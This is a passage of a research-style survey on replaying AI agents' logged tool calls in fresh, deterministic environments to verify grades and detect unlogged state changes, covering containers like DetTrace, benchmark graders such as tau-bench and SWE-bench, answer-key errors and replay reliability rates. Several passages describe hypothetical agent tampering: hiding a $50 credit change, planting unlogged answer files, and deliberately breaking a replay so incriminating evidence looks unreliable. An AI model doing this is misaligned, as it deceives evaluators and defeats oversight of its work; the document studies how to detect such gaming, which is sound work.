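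Hidden inputs are hard to list in advance, so it helps to look for them by deliberately changing the environment. The Reproducible Builds project builds each Debian software package twice, changing the computer name, network domain and environment variables between builds, to check whether the results match. An evaluator could make similar changes when replaying the honest test script suggested earlier. If changing the time zone changes the grade, the evaluator has found a hidden input before it leads anyone to wrongly suspect an agent.

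Such inputs are common in software builds. Navarro Leija and colleagues built each of 15,761 packages from an old version of Debian twice, under different conditions. No package came out identical both times, because the finished archives contained timestamps. After the researchers removed the timestamps, 24% matched. The Debian Wiki also lists folder names, file order and random numbers as causes of differences. Graders seldom require identical files, so well over 24% of honest agent runs should keep their grade in a replay. But an evaluator who compares hashes of compiled files can expect many false alarms.

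### Deterministic containers

DetTrace controls many of these sources at once. It runs a program in a container, intercepts its requests to the operating system and replaces any answer that could vary. It generates random numbers from a seed and advances the clock with each request for the time. The result then depends only on the container's settings and starting files.

DetTrace's designers found that giving every file the same modification time broke a common setup program, which creates a new file and checks that it is newer than an old one. DetTrace therefore gives new files later times in a repeatable sequence. When the designers tried a second type of computer, they found that folders with identical contents could have different reported sizes, so they made the reported size repeatable too. They then built 1,000 randomly chosen packages on both computers, and all of them matched.

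Of the 15,761 Debian packages, 12,130 (77%) finished building inside DetTrace, and all of those produced identical results both times. The others used features that DetTrace didn't support or took more than two hours to build. The slowdown depended heavily on the type of work.

| Work | Running time in DetTrace, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Building software packages, overall | 3.49 times |
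| clustal, a biology program, with 16 processes | Less than 1.02 times |
| hmmer, another biology program, with 16 processes | 1.56 times |
| raxml, a third biology program, with 16 processes | 6.2 times |
| Training an image model, compared with 16 processor cores | 11.94 to 17.49 times |
| Training the same models, compared with one thread | 1.08 to 1.51 times |

Programs that mostly calculate slow down only a little, but constantly reading and writing files slows a program much more. DetTrace also runs a program's threads one at a time, which is why model training slows down so much compared with a normal run on 16 cores. The figure for building software is again the best guide for a coding agent's commands, so a slowdown of three or four times is a reasonable first guess. The whole live run would slow down by less, because the time the model takes to respond stays the same.

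The live run has to take place in such a container too. If only the replay uses it, repeated replays can agree with one another and still differ from the live run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's copies did. The evaluator still has to save the starting image. In a message titled *Research on Reproducible Builds*, Navarro Leija (2020) told another developer that DetTrace's users should download a standard file system for this purpose, and admitted that this was a bit clunky.

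DetTrace doesn't support network sockets, so an agent couldn't start a web server and send it a request, even within the same container. Hermit, its successor, runs thousands of programs, including more than 90% of the test programs that Meta tried. Meta guarantees identical runs only for programs that don't use an external network, so the evaluator still needs recorded responses or a stand-in for every outside service.

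These containers also need upkeep. Bernhard M. reports in *Build Reproducibility in Debian* that DetTrace needed regular updates because Linux keeps adding system calls. And DetTrace assumes that programs are well behaved. It marks certain unpredictable processor instructions as unavailable, but a program can use them anyway. An agent could use them to make its replay fail, perhaps so that an incriminating replay looks unreliable.

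### Deciding whether to accept a replay

Some hidden differences may remain even with these controls, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which replays to trust. The Accio Team has such a rule for training Occamy-1.0, a model for office work. The team wants to restart tasks from intermediate points so that the model can practice recovering from difficult situations. Its system restores a saved state, replays the earlier actions from a rebuilt starting state, or reconnects to a session that is still open.

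The system accepts the restored state only if its fingerprints match and the conditions the grader needs are in place. It rejects the state if the environment has changed, a required package is missing, or rebuilding the environment twice gives different results. A setup script that adds a line to a file each time it runs would cause the last problem. The team excludes these cases rather than counting them as model failures.

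That works well for training, where losing some examples does little harm. An evaluator who always followed the same rule would discard the runs that matter most, because an unlogged change also makes the fingerprints differ. The evaluator should reject a replay if its starting fingerprint is wrong, since the comparison would be unfair to the agent. If the starting states match but a difference appears later, the evaluator should keep both runs and find the action where they first diverged.

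## Graders that execute actions on a fresh copy

Many benchmarks already execute a list of actions on a fresh copy of an environment, mostly to work out the right answer and seldom to catch an agent that has tampered with its sandbox. They run reference actions, the tool calls that the benchmark's designers consider a correct solution, and compare the agent's result with the result of those calls. If only the reference actions run on the fresh copy, the grader still takes the agent's result from the live state, so the grade is reliable only if the agent hasn't tampered with that state. A few graders also replay the agent's own calls on a fresh copy.

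### Goal states built from reference actions

In *τ-bench*, each task has a hidden instruction for a simulated customer, played by a language model, and a list of the database writes that a correct agent would make. The tools are Python functions that always have the same effect on the same database, so running the listed writes on the starting database produces the goal state. The agent passes only if its final database is identical to that state.

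In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. A customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose. The simulated customer has hidden instructions to pick whichever option saves more money, but to ask for both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the only correct write is to return the bottle and refund the credit card. The agent can look up any number of orders beforehand. The grader also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", and the agent fails if either is missing.

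*τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent could pass this test and still break the shop's rules. For example, it could issue the return before the customer has confirmed it, and the final database would be the same either way. Replaying the tool calls would also miss this, unless the evaluator checked where the customer's messages fell between the calls.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) also compares the final database with a goal state built by replaying actions, but it divides the work among several participants. When a participant proposes a tool call, the environment runs it only after checking that the participant may use that tool and that the arguments are acceptable. A log from such a system has to distinguish proposals from the calls that ran, because replaying a rejected proposal could change a database that the live run left unchanged.

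That environment also has no operation that restores an earlier state, which makes comparing end states a stricter check. In an ordinary shop database, an agent could add $50 of store credit, use it, then remove it before the grader ran. If no write can be undone, the agent can't hide a change this way.

### Running the agent's calls again

NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* describes the clearest example of a grader that replays the agent's own calls. The grader is part of an environment for training models to do office work. The model has 27 tools and five databases, for email, calendars, web analytics, projects and customers, and can take up to six steps of tool calls per task.

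In one task, John is taking over all of Akira's sales leads that are interested in software, and the model has to reassign them. The reference solution looks up both email addresses, searches for the matching customers, finds three, and changes the owner of each one. Grading then takes four steps:

1. The grader extracts every tool call from the model's response and leaves out the results that the model saw.
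2. It runs those calls in a fresh environment.
3. It runs the six reference calls in another fresh environment.
4. It compares the final states of all five databases, and the model passes only if every one matches.

Only the three updates change anything, so a model could search in a different order, or search twice, and still pass. The updates contain the customer numbers as fixed arguments, so the replay doesn't depend on the search results. A model that guessed the three numbers would also pass.

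When a call fails during the live run, the environment returns the error to the model so it can correct the call. The failed call stays in the log, and the replay runs it again before the corrected one. This is harmless if the failed call changes nothing. But if a tool saved some of its changes before it failed, the replay would need to save the same ones.

This grader never uses the agent's live databases, so an unlogged change can't cause the agent to pass. But the grader would also miss an unlogged change like the unexplained $50 in the refund example. Ignoring the live databases is reasonable for training, since the grader needs only the model's response and the reference calls.

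Yuan and colleagues compare the end states of two runs of the same task, so they don't need a person to write a reference answer. Because both runs may reach the same wrong outcome, their system also checks whether the task, the tool calls, their results and the final evidence are consistent with each other. Tasks that only require looking something up don't change the state, so for these the system compares the answer with evidence collected during the first run.

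*AJ-Bench* replays the agent's actions and lets an AI judge inspect the result. Each task gets its own rebuilt environment, so several evaluations can run at once, and graphical tasks run on isolated cloud machines. The judge can open a file or try a button that the benchmark's designers didn't think to check. However, if the replay diverged from the live run, the judge may blame the agent for a fault in the replay.

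Reproducing a score is much easier than reproducing a result. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from read-only sensor logs, distinguishes the two. In trajectory rescoring, as it calls the first, the evaluator applies an unchanged grader to the saved messages, calls and outputs without running any tool again. A reproducible score alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent's actions worked.

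Benchmark designers can make a real replay more dependable by planning for it from the start. ChemWorld, an environment built for replay, reproduced a run of 15 actions with no numerical mismatch. That is encouraging, but the bug-fixing agents Shen and colleagues studied averaged 61 steps and worked in sandboxes not designed to repeat exactly.

### A phone repair that takes two people

In most of these benchmarks, only the agent can change the environment. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, lets the simulated customer change it too. In its telecom tasks, the agent works for a phone company and the customer controls a simulated phone. The customer has 30 tools, half of which change something, for example by switching airplane mode on or off.

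Each task consists of three kinds of function calls. Initialization calls create the fault, solution calls repair it, and assertions test whether the repair worked. For the simplest fault, the benchmark turns on airplane mode, the solution is for the customer to turn it off, and the assertion checks that the phone has service.

The designers combine simple faults into longer tasks and use a program to check each combination. Suppose a task starts with airplane mode on and mobile data off, and the customer needs a working data connection:

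| Step | Airplane mode | Mobile data | Does the assertion pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the initialization calls | On | Off | No |
| Toggle airplane mode | Off | Off | No |
| Toggle mobile data | Off | On | Yes |

The program runs the solution calls on the broken phone and confirms that all the assertions pass at the end but not earlier, because otherwise part of the solution would be unnecessary. Running these calls tests the task itself before any agent attempts it. The designers generated 2,285 tasks this way and chose 114 of them for the benchmark.

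During the live run, the agent has to get the customer to make these changes. It might ask what the phone's status bar shows, learn that airplane mode is on, and tell the customer to turn it off. In the telecom tasks, the grader then uses only the assertions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

A replay of this run has to include the customer's tool calls as well as the agent's. If the evaluator replayed only the agent's calls, airplane mode would stay on and the evaluator would mark a successful run as failed. One missing or repeated toggle would also leave airplane mode in the wrong state, whereas a command to turn it off would give the same result however many times it ran.

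The simulated customer can also make mistakes. *τ²-bench* reports an error rate of 16% for the telecom customer, with critical errors in 6% of cases. In the retail tasks of the original benchmark, the rates were 40% and 12%. If the customer gives the agent the wrong instruction and the agent follows it, the replay will reproduce the wrong end state, and only someone who reads the conversation can tell whose mistake it was.

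### Checking the state after every turn

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used test of how well models call functions in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. In its multi-turn tasks, a user makes a series of requests. The grader runs the model's calls and the reference calls on separate copies of the starting configuration. At the end of each turn, the grader compares the resulting states value by value, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the benchmark.

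The first task in a copy of the data on Hugging Face shows why this comparison isn't enough. The user first asks the model to create a folder called temp and move final_report.pdf into it. Afterward, both copies of the environment should contain the new folder with the report inside. If the model put the report somewhere else, the states differ and the grader finds the error.

The user then asks the model to search the report for "budget analysis". A search changes nothing, so the state would be the same whether or not the model ran it. The grader therefore also checks whether the model made the necessary calls. It allows extra steps, such as listing a folder several times. EvalScope calls the state check state-based evaluation and recommends it for writes. It calls the check on the model's calls response-based evaluation and recommends it for reads.

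Checking each turn is stricter than checking only the end. If a model puts a report in the wrong folder in the first turn and corrects this in the third, the final state is right, but the check after the first turn fails. Someone who cares only about the end result might find this harsh.

### Matching calls without running them

A grader can avoid execution by comparing the agent's calls with the reference calls. Agents Research Environments, which Meta published in 2025, compares only the actions that write something. The agent can read anything, but each of its writes must match one in the reference solution. Exact comparison works for identifiers, and a language model can judge whether differently worded messages mean the same thing.

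Matching calls takes little compute and doesn't require a second environment, but it doesn't show that the calls worked. Suppose the correct solution is to create a folder and then move a file into it. A grader that ignored order would accept the same two calls in reverse, although executing them would show that the move fails because the folder doesn't exist yet.

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) uses both methods. It searches the whole run for each reference call, in any order, and calculates the share it finds. It also warns that finding every correct call doesn't rule out harmful extra ones. If an agent made the right refund and then cancelled a different order, the search would still find every reference call. The benchmark therefore starts a new server for each task and compares a hash of the final state with a hash of the goal state, so the cancelled order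 would cause a failure.

However, comparing hashes shows only whether two states match. If one character in one row differs, the hash changes, and the evaluator can't tell which row it was. It would be better to save the full states as well and use the hash as a quick first test. MobileGym (2026) compares the full state, which also means that an unwanted change anywhere counts against the agent.

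Other graders re-execute the artifact the agent produced. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives an agent a bug report from a real Python project. The grader applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project, then runs tests that failed before the bug was fixed and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass.

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. The agent submits its code with a script meant to run the experiments. The evaluator runs this script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the code and results against a detailed list of requirements. This repeats much more of the work than applying a patch does, because the experiments run again and produce new results. It is still artifact re-execution, because the evaluator runs the submitted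 code and doesn't use the action log.

| Grader | What runs on a fresh copy | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* | Reference writes | The agent's live database against the goal state, plus required text in its messages |
| NVIDIA | The agent's calls and the reference calls | The final states of five databases |
| Berkeley, multi-turn | The model's calls and the reference calls | The state after each turn, plus the necessary calls |
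| Agents Research Environments | Nothing | The agent's writes against the reference writes |
| SWE-bench | The project with the agent's patch | Test results |
| PaperBench | The agent's script | The code and results, judged against a list of requirements |

When a task's result is a change to a shared database, such as a refund, the more natural check is to run the agent's calls again, because rerunning a patch or a script can't grade that kind of task.

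### Errors in the answer key

All graders that use reference actions depend on those actions being right. HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents run by a research group at Princeton, includes the airline tasks from the original benchmark. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or description, so the group also publishes results for only the other 26, a set described in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

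Some of the 24 tasks have incorrect answers, with wrong passenger details or values of the wrong type. If the reference action records the number of bags as the text "2" and the agent correctly enters the number 2, an exact comparison fails, though a person would see no difference. Other reference actions break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. Some descriptions are ambiguous, and some tasks request actions that are impossible because they refer to dates in the past.

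A task can include an impossible date even when the evaluator freezes the clock. The example policy in *τ-bench* sets the current time to 15 May 2024, so if a customer asked to book a flight for 10 May, the request would be impossible.

These errors both raise and lower scores. The highest accuracy that Princeton HAL lists for the full set is 58.8%, or about 29 of 50 tasks. Only 26 tasks have no known problem, so that agent must have passed at least three of the others on average. It may have coped with an ambiguous description or broken the policy in the same way as the reference solution. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would fail some tasks.

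A replay can't detect an error in the answer key, because it only shows whether the recorded actions reproduce the live state. If an honest agent correctly refuses to cancel a flight, the live and replayed states will match, and a grader whose answer key wrongly includes the cancellation will fail both.

Running the reference actions finds some errors but not others. In *τ-bench*, the tools enforce some rules. If a reference action uses a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error, and a designer who looks at the output will notice. Other rules appear only in the written policy. The airline's tools accept any number of paid bags, although the correct number depends on the customer's membership and cabin class. A reference action with the wrong number would run without an error and produce a false goal state.

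The designers tested each task by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, revising the instructions where the outcome was unclear, and repeating this until they saw no more ambiguity. They ran more than 40 trials of each retail task and examined the tasks with low success rates. They often made the reference solution by editing a copy of the agent's actions, which was easier than writing one from scratch. This procedure is better at finding tasks that almost no agent can pass than at finding mistakes that the agent and the designer both made, since the agent then passes and the task looks fine.

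Even after this work, a manual review of 40 failed retail runs attributed four of them to a typo or ambiguity in the instruction, according to a history of *τ-bench*. Outside users later found many more problems. The maintainers included fixes from an Amazon audit and corrections from Anthropic in a new version, τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. It corrects wrong expected actions as well as ambiguous instructions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

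*BTS-AgentBench* can look for such errors more systematically, by recomputing the time windows, tool outputs and correct answers for every task from the original sensor data. If a stored answer differs from the recomputed one, an error occurred somewhere between the data and the answer key. Another replay repeats the task selection to confirm that the same rules choose the same tasks. These replays work well for data that never changes, but they would still reproduce an error in the rules themselves.

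#### Bugs on both sides of the comparison

A bug in the environment can affect the agent's state and the goal state equally. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark for the Inspect framework, describes one in the banking tasks. The agent can report a discrepancy in an account's interest, but the original database has no table for these reports, so the tool silently fails to save them. The developers of Inspect Evals added the table and say that this doesn't affect the scores, because the same code builds both the expected database and the actual one.

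That is true for an agent that files the report, since its database matches the expected one with or without the table. If an agent forgets to file it, its database still matches in the original environment, where filing a report doesn't change the database, but no longer matches once the table is added. The original grader could tell these agents apart only if the task also checked for the call itself.

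An evaluator can delete one write from the reference solution and run the solution again. If the goal state stays the same, the grader can't detect whether an agent made that write. *τ²-bench* similarly checks that a fault persists until the last call in the solution.

A second implementation also helps, since it makes silent failures easier to notice. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once on each task and compared the success rates with those on the official leaderboard, which used four attempts per task:

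| Tasks | Inspect Evals | Official leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 95.8% |

The differences are all smaller than the standard errors of the Inspect results, so the two versions seem to grade about equally strictly. But the averages could be similar even if the two graders disagree on some tasks, and both versions use tasks from the same source, including any wrong answers.

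### Tasks with several right answers

Comparing a final database with a single goal state works only if the task has one correct outcome. *τ-bench* gives the example of a customer whose payment method isn't specified. The customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in another, and although both are acceptable, they lead to different databases. *τ-bench* avoids this by specifying the customer's preferences in detail, as it does for Mei Davis.

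One NVIDIA task gives the exact subject and text of an email, so it is fair to require an exact match with the reference. Real requests are often less specific. If the user had said only "tell John about tomorrow's meeting", many different emails would be acceptable, and almost none would match the reference.

Assertions are more tolerant because they test only the part of the state that matters. The telecom grader in *τ²-bench* accepts any repair that restores the phone's service. But assertions can miss side effects. If an agent restored service but also moved the customer to a more expensive plan, an assertion about service would still pass. An evaluator can catch such changes by using assertions for the parts of the state with several right answers and requiring everything else to stay the same.

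Building the environment also takes a lot of work, because someone has to write every tool, fill the databases with believable data and make sure that the same call always has the same effect. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (February 2026) proposes a method that avoids most of this work. Designers write a scenario with the user's goal, the relevant facts, the expected final state and the behavior they expect from the agent. Language models then simulate the interaction. Another model reads the record and infers what the database would contain, and a judge model uses this inferred state to decide whether the agent achieved the goal.

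In the refund example, the model would infer from the refund tool's success message that order 5017 was refunded. A designer could add a new kind of order in an afternoon by describing it, without writing code, and the judge could accept differently worded emails. These advantages may well outweigh the loss of precision when comparing models on many kinds of conversation.

However, an inferred state is a much weaker check for tampering than a replay. It is based on the record of the conversation, so it can't include changes missing from that record, such as the unexplained $50. If a tool reported success without saving anything, as the banking tool did, the model would probably infer that the write had worked. A replay on a real database would show that it hadn't. The model could also infer different states from the same log on different runs, which would add a new source of nondeterminism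 to the grading.

Agreement between the judge model and human graders would not settle this, because people who read the same record would miss the same $50. A more direct test would use a benchmark with a real database. The evaluator could compare the final state the model infers from each log with the actual database, and count both the changes it missed and the ones it invented. The test should include some runs with false tool messages and unlogged writes, where an accurate reading of the log gives the wrong state.

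Deterministic environments are also becoming easier to build, because language models can write the code. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues had a model draft the requirements, then write the tools, a simulated database and tests for them. People corrected the code until every test passed. The finished environment is an ordinary program that runs without a model, so it can execute the same actions repeatedly.

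## How often real agent runs replay correctly

In published experiments, between 59% and 98% of agent runs replayed successfully. The agents and sandboxes varied, but most of the gap comes from how the researchers defined success. The strictest tests required every command to print the same output as in the live run, while the most lenient only required the grader to return a result.

### Stopping at the first mismatch

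Shen and colleagues replayed 94 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench. They cut off network access, used the step-by-step comparison described earlier, and dropped each run at its first mismatch. Of the 94 runs, 70 (74%) matched to the end. The rate was 72% for a smaller model, whose runs were longer.

An exact comparison would have failed far more often, because a test program may print "12 passed in 0.41s" one time and "12 passed in 0.43s" the next. The 26 masking rules hide such values, but only where the surrounding text identifies them, such as a number labeled as a process ID. The team finalized the rules on scripted dry runs before the first agent run, so it couldn't add a rule later to make a failing replay pass.

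Some outputs also needed a looser comparison. In 28 of the 70 successful replays, the masked outputs seem to have matched exactly throughout. Another 32 matched only after the team sorted the lines, which handles folder listings that appear in a different order. The other 10 matched only in how many times each character appeared. This last comparison is risky because "3 passed, 0 failed" and "0 passed, 3 failed" contain the same characters. The fingerprint gives some protection because it includes the return code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded.

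In the 24 failed replays, the first mismatch came at a median of step 17, and half came between steps 9 and 38. The mismatch was in the printed output in 22 cases, a return code in one, and the list of changed files in one. Seven came from Python scripts, seven from test runs, five from commands that wrote files, and five from "git stash", which sets changes aside for later. When a later command restores the changes and drops the saved copy, Git prints that copy's hash, which differs in a replay because it depends partly on when Git made the copy. Other commands printed random tokens or listed items in an order that varies between runs.

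These differences often don't matter to the task, but the replay stopped at the first one, so nobody knows how many of the 24 runs would have ended with the right files and the same grade. The 74% is therefore a minimum for how often the replay would have reached the same end state, as far as the fingerprint can detect.

The kind of command in a run seems to matter more than the number of commands, though the samples are small. Of the 20 failed runs that used up the 100-step limit, 18 replayed correctly (90%), compared with 29 of the 44 that ended earlier (66%). If every command were equally likely to diverge, losing 26% of runs with an average of 61 steps would mean about one mismatch per 200 commands, and only about 61% of 100-step runs would replay correctly. Shen and colleagues suggest that runs that hit the limit rarely reach the commands that print changing values.

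An evaluator looking for cheats would mostly replay successful runs, whereas this study was about why agents fail. It included ten successful runs to test the AI judges, and eight of those runs replayed correctly. Ten runs are too few to show whether successes replay better or worse than failures.

### Continuing after a mismatch

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) let the replay continue. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, including a phone and a payment service. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and reran the recorded code in fresh containers without network access.

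They controlled randomness either by setting the seed once at the start or by resetting it before every step. They replayed each run twice with each method and counted a match only if both replays matched. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched. "Verdict" means the pass or fail result together with the number of tests passed and failed.

| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every step |
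|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One long run never finished within the time limit, so its end state is unknown.

With the seed set once, 29 runs failed the strict comparison. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was in text related to a login token's expiry. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, 24 of those 25 ended with the same database and verdict as the recording. The other was the run that never finished.

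The remaining four runs printed exactly what the live run had printed and got the same verdict, but their databases differed. The phone app's user records, text messages and password-reset codes were different, so Liu and Lu ruled out the possibility that the database had merely saved the same changes in a different order. Comparing databases worked better here than comparing printed output, because it gave fewer false alarms and also caught these four runs, which an evaluator who compared only the output would have missed.

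This suggests that many of Shen and colleagues' 24 failed replays might also have ended correctly. But it is only suggestive, because nearly all the AppWorld mismatches had one cause, while mismatches in code repositories have many.

The AppWorld results also support the idea that the kind of action matters more than the length of the run. When the random seed was set once, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strict comparison, but only one of the 30 with more logins did. Only 4 of the 24 long runs passed, but 21 of the 24 passed when the seed was reset before every step. Resetting it was probably closer to what the original harness did, though Liu and Lu couldn't establish how that harness handled randomness. Resetting doesn't work in general, because a program that expects different random numbers at each step may get the same one repeatedly.

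The agreement on verdicts is weaker evidence of correct replay than it seems, because all 71 live runs had failed, and a failed run will usually fail again even if the replay goes somewhat wrong. Matching the number of passed tests is a stricter comparison, but these runs can't show how often a successful run would also succeed on replay.

#### State that no comparison covered

One run with 65 steps and 20 logins passed every comparison under both methods, and the two replayed databases had identical rows. Liu and Lu then sent the same request for a password-reset code to both copies of the app. The replies matched, but the copies stored different codes because their random generators had reached different positions, as in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment.

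The copies also differed in their login tokens. The original log had the same token at every login, while the replay with the seed set once created 20 different ones. Only the first token appeared in the printed output, so none of the comparisons revealed the difference. When Liu and Lu logged out of the current session and then used the first token to change a playlist, one copy accepted the change and the other rejected it.

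A grader that only reads the final database wouldn't detect either difference. But a grader that keeps using the apps might, and so might an AI judge that explores the replayed environment, as in *AJ-Bench*.

The evaluator's own tools can also cause mismatches. When Liu and Lu exported the database after running AppWorld's grader instead of before, strict matches fell from 42 to 35 with the seed set once, and from 68 to 58 with the seed reset before every step. The agent's data was intact, but the grader had redirected the export to a different database. Saving the replayed state before starting the grader avoids this problem.

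Runs that use simple tools replay much more reliably. Liu and Lu also replayed each of 12 runs from the Berkeley function-calling benchmark twice and found no mismatch in any returned value, visible state or verdict. They chose the 12 to cover different tools, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. Most of the calls were simulated file operations.

### Checking only that the grader runs

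*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate. To study whether agents notice their own mistakes, the researchers needed to grade each agent's first complete attempt, before it checked or repaired anything. Three AI judges read each log and located the tool call that completed the attempt. The researchers then replayed the log up to that call in a fresh environment and ran the official grader.

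The replayed runs came from ten models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Of 2,549 replays, 2,498 (98.00%) produced a valid grade, and the rate for individual models ranged from 96.5% to 99.6%. The other 51 either failed to replay or gave an invalid grader result.

This is by far the largest experiment, and it shows that replaying thousands of terminal runs is practical. However, Luo and colleagues didn't compare the replayed state with the live one. A replay could install a different version of a package, end with a broken program and still produce a valid grade of "fail". They also had no live grade to compare it with, because the grader had originally run only at the end.

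Such errors would probably bias the study's findings in one direction, making some first attempts look worse than they were and the agents' later repairs look more successful. Luo and colleagues could estimate this effect by replaying complete runs and comparing the grades with those from the live runs.

*SWE-Residual* applies a slightly stricter test to its environments, which must contain an earlier agent's finished but incorrect work. For repository tasks, the researchers apply the earlier agent's patch to a clean copy of the code, which is artifact re-execution. For terminal tasks, they replay everything the agent typed. They then check that an agent can work in the environment and that the original grader still fails the earlier work.

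| Outcome | Replayed terminal runs | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates after human review | 37 | 170 |
| Lost because the replay failed or the patch didn't apply | 1 | 2 |
| Lost because the environment was unusable | 2 | 1 |
| Lost because there was no valid grade or the task no longer failed | 1 | 2 |
| Kept | 33 (89%) | 165 (97%) |

Less can go wrong with a patch because applying it doesn't repeat any of the agent's commands. Both rates may overstate reliability, since the researchers had already removed runs that ended in infrastructure failures, such as unavailable network resources. A wrong replay can also easily pass a check that only requires a failed task to fail again.

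#### Saving running programs

The terminal runs in *SWE-Residual* can leave programs running, including virtual machines. Shen and colleagues save ordinary container images at intervals during a replay, but these hold files but no running programs. *SWE-Residual* therefore uses CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running processes and their memory. The researchers replay the log once, save a checkpoint, and give each new agent its own restored copy. If a virtual machine was running, they check that it and the services needed for the task still work after the restore.

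An evaluator could also save a checkpoint after a replay and try several graders on copies of it. If one test changes the database, the next can start from a fresh copy instead of another replay, which might turn out differently. The checkpoint doesn't make the replay more accurate, because every copy contains any mistakes made before the checkpoint was saved. A checkpoint of the live sandbox could not replace the replay, because it would also preserve any tampering.

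Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that also starts agents from what failed attempts left behind, here gpt-4o-mini's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Models scored 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% in the original setting. They did worse even when they received only the altered environment, with no account of the earlier actions. Something in the rebuilt environments therefore made the tasks harder, but it could have been either the effects of the failed attempts or errors in the reconstruction. Letta doesn't report how many replays matched the original runs.

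Taken together, the rates mostly follow the strictness of the check:

| Source | What the researchers ran again | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lu, seed set once | All recorded code | Same output, database and verdict | 42 of 71 (59%) |
| Shen and colleagues | All recorded commands | Same masked output and fingerprint at every step | 70 of 94 (74%) |
| *SWE-Residual*, terminal tasks | All terminal input | Usable environment that still fails the task | 33 of 37 (89%) |
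| Liu and Lu, the same replays | All recorded code | Same database and verdict | 66 of 71 (93%) |
| *SWE-Residual*, repository tasks | The agent's patch | Usable environment that still fails the task | 165 of 170 (97%) |
| Luo and colleagues | Commands up to the first complete attempt | A valid grade | 2,498 of 2,549 (98%) |

The two rows from Liu and Lu are the best evidence for this explanation because they have the same runs and replay method and differ only in the comparison. The other rows also differ in their tasks, agents and length of the replayed log.

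### Rebuilding an environment from the log

All these experiments began with a copy of the original starting environment. Some recent projects instead try to infer the environment from the log. They report the share of logs they could turn into usable tasks, which differs from how often an honest run replays correctly.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the files that appear in an agent's log, each as it was before the agent changed it. The system goes through the recorded reads, writes and edits in order, without running the agent's commands. An AI judge then decides whether the recovered files give an agent enough to work on the task. The judge found the files sufficient in only 40.2% of terminal environments and 20.1% of software repositories. After another agent filled in missing files and dependencies, the rates rose to 93.5% and 77.1%.

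Most of an environment's contents never appear in the log because the agent has no reason to open them. This is another reason to save the starting image, even if the log is complete. The files the second agent added may be good enough for practice tasks, but nobody can know whether they match the originals.

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of people using a terminal, which developers share on a public website. A model turns each recording into a clean script by removing typos and failed attempts. An agent then builds a container, runs the script, and repairs the container until the script finishes without an error. The researchers selected 9,492 of 80,870 recordings and built working environments for 5,035 of them. Further tests reduced these to 1,530 tasks.

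More than 90% of the failed builds ran out of budget or hit an error in the harness. Under 2% failed for reasons such as a network error or a base image that no longer existed. Chu and colleagues had already excluded recordings that needed unreachable web addresses or proprietary software, so the second figure may understate how often old recordings fail because something they need is unavailable.

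This method can't check for tampering, because it adjusts the environment until the logged commands succeed. Suppose something created an answer file during the live run without a log entry, and a logged command later copied it. In a clean environment the copy would fail, giving the evaluator evidence of tampering. An agent repairing the environment would treat the file as a missing requirement and might add it.

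*Trace2Eval* (2026) also repairs the environment, and it does so during the replay, so it has the same problem. But it also compares the output of each tool call with the recorded output and combines the results into a score, where 1 means full agreement, and this score could be useful elsewhere. An evaluator could use it to distinguish a run with one odd line from a run that went wrong halfway. The score shouldn't decide the outcome alone, because a run of 60 calls with one mismatch would score about 0.98 on a simple average, and that mismatch might be the tampering.

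### How many alarms are real

Whether a 26% failure rate is acceptable depends on how common unlogged changes are. Let p be the share of runs that contain one, d the share of those that the replay detects, and f the share of honest runs that diverge. The share of flagged runs that really contain an unlogged change is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs contain an unlogged change, and the replay always detects it. If honest runs diverge as often as Shen and colleagues' replays failed, 26% of the 980 honest runs give false alarms. The evaluator then gets about 275 flagged runs, of which 20 contain an unlogged change. If only 2% of honest runs diverge, about 40 runs are flagged, and about half of them contain an unlogged change.

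| Honest runs that diverge | Basis for the rate | False alarms | Real cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | Liu and Lu, output, database and verdict | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 26% | Shen and colleagues | 255 | 20 | 7% |
| 5.6% | Liu and Lu, database and verdict | 55 | 20 | 27% |
| 2% | Assumed | 20 | 20 | 50% |

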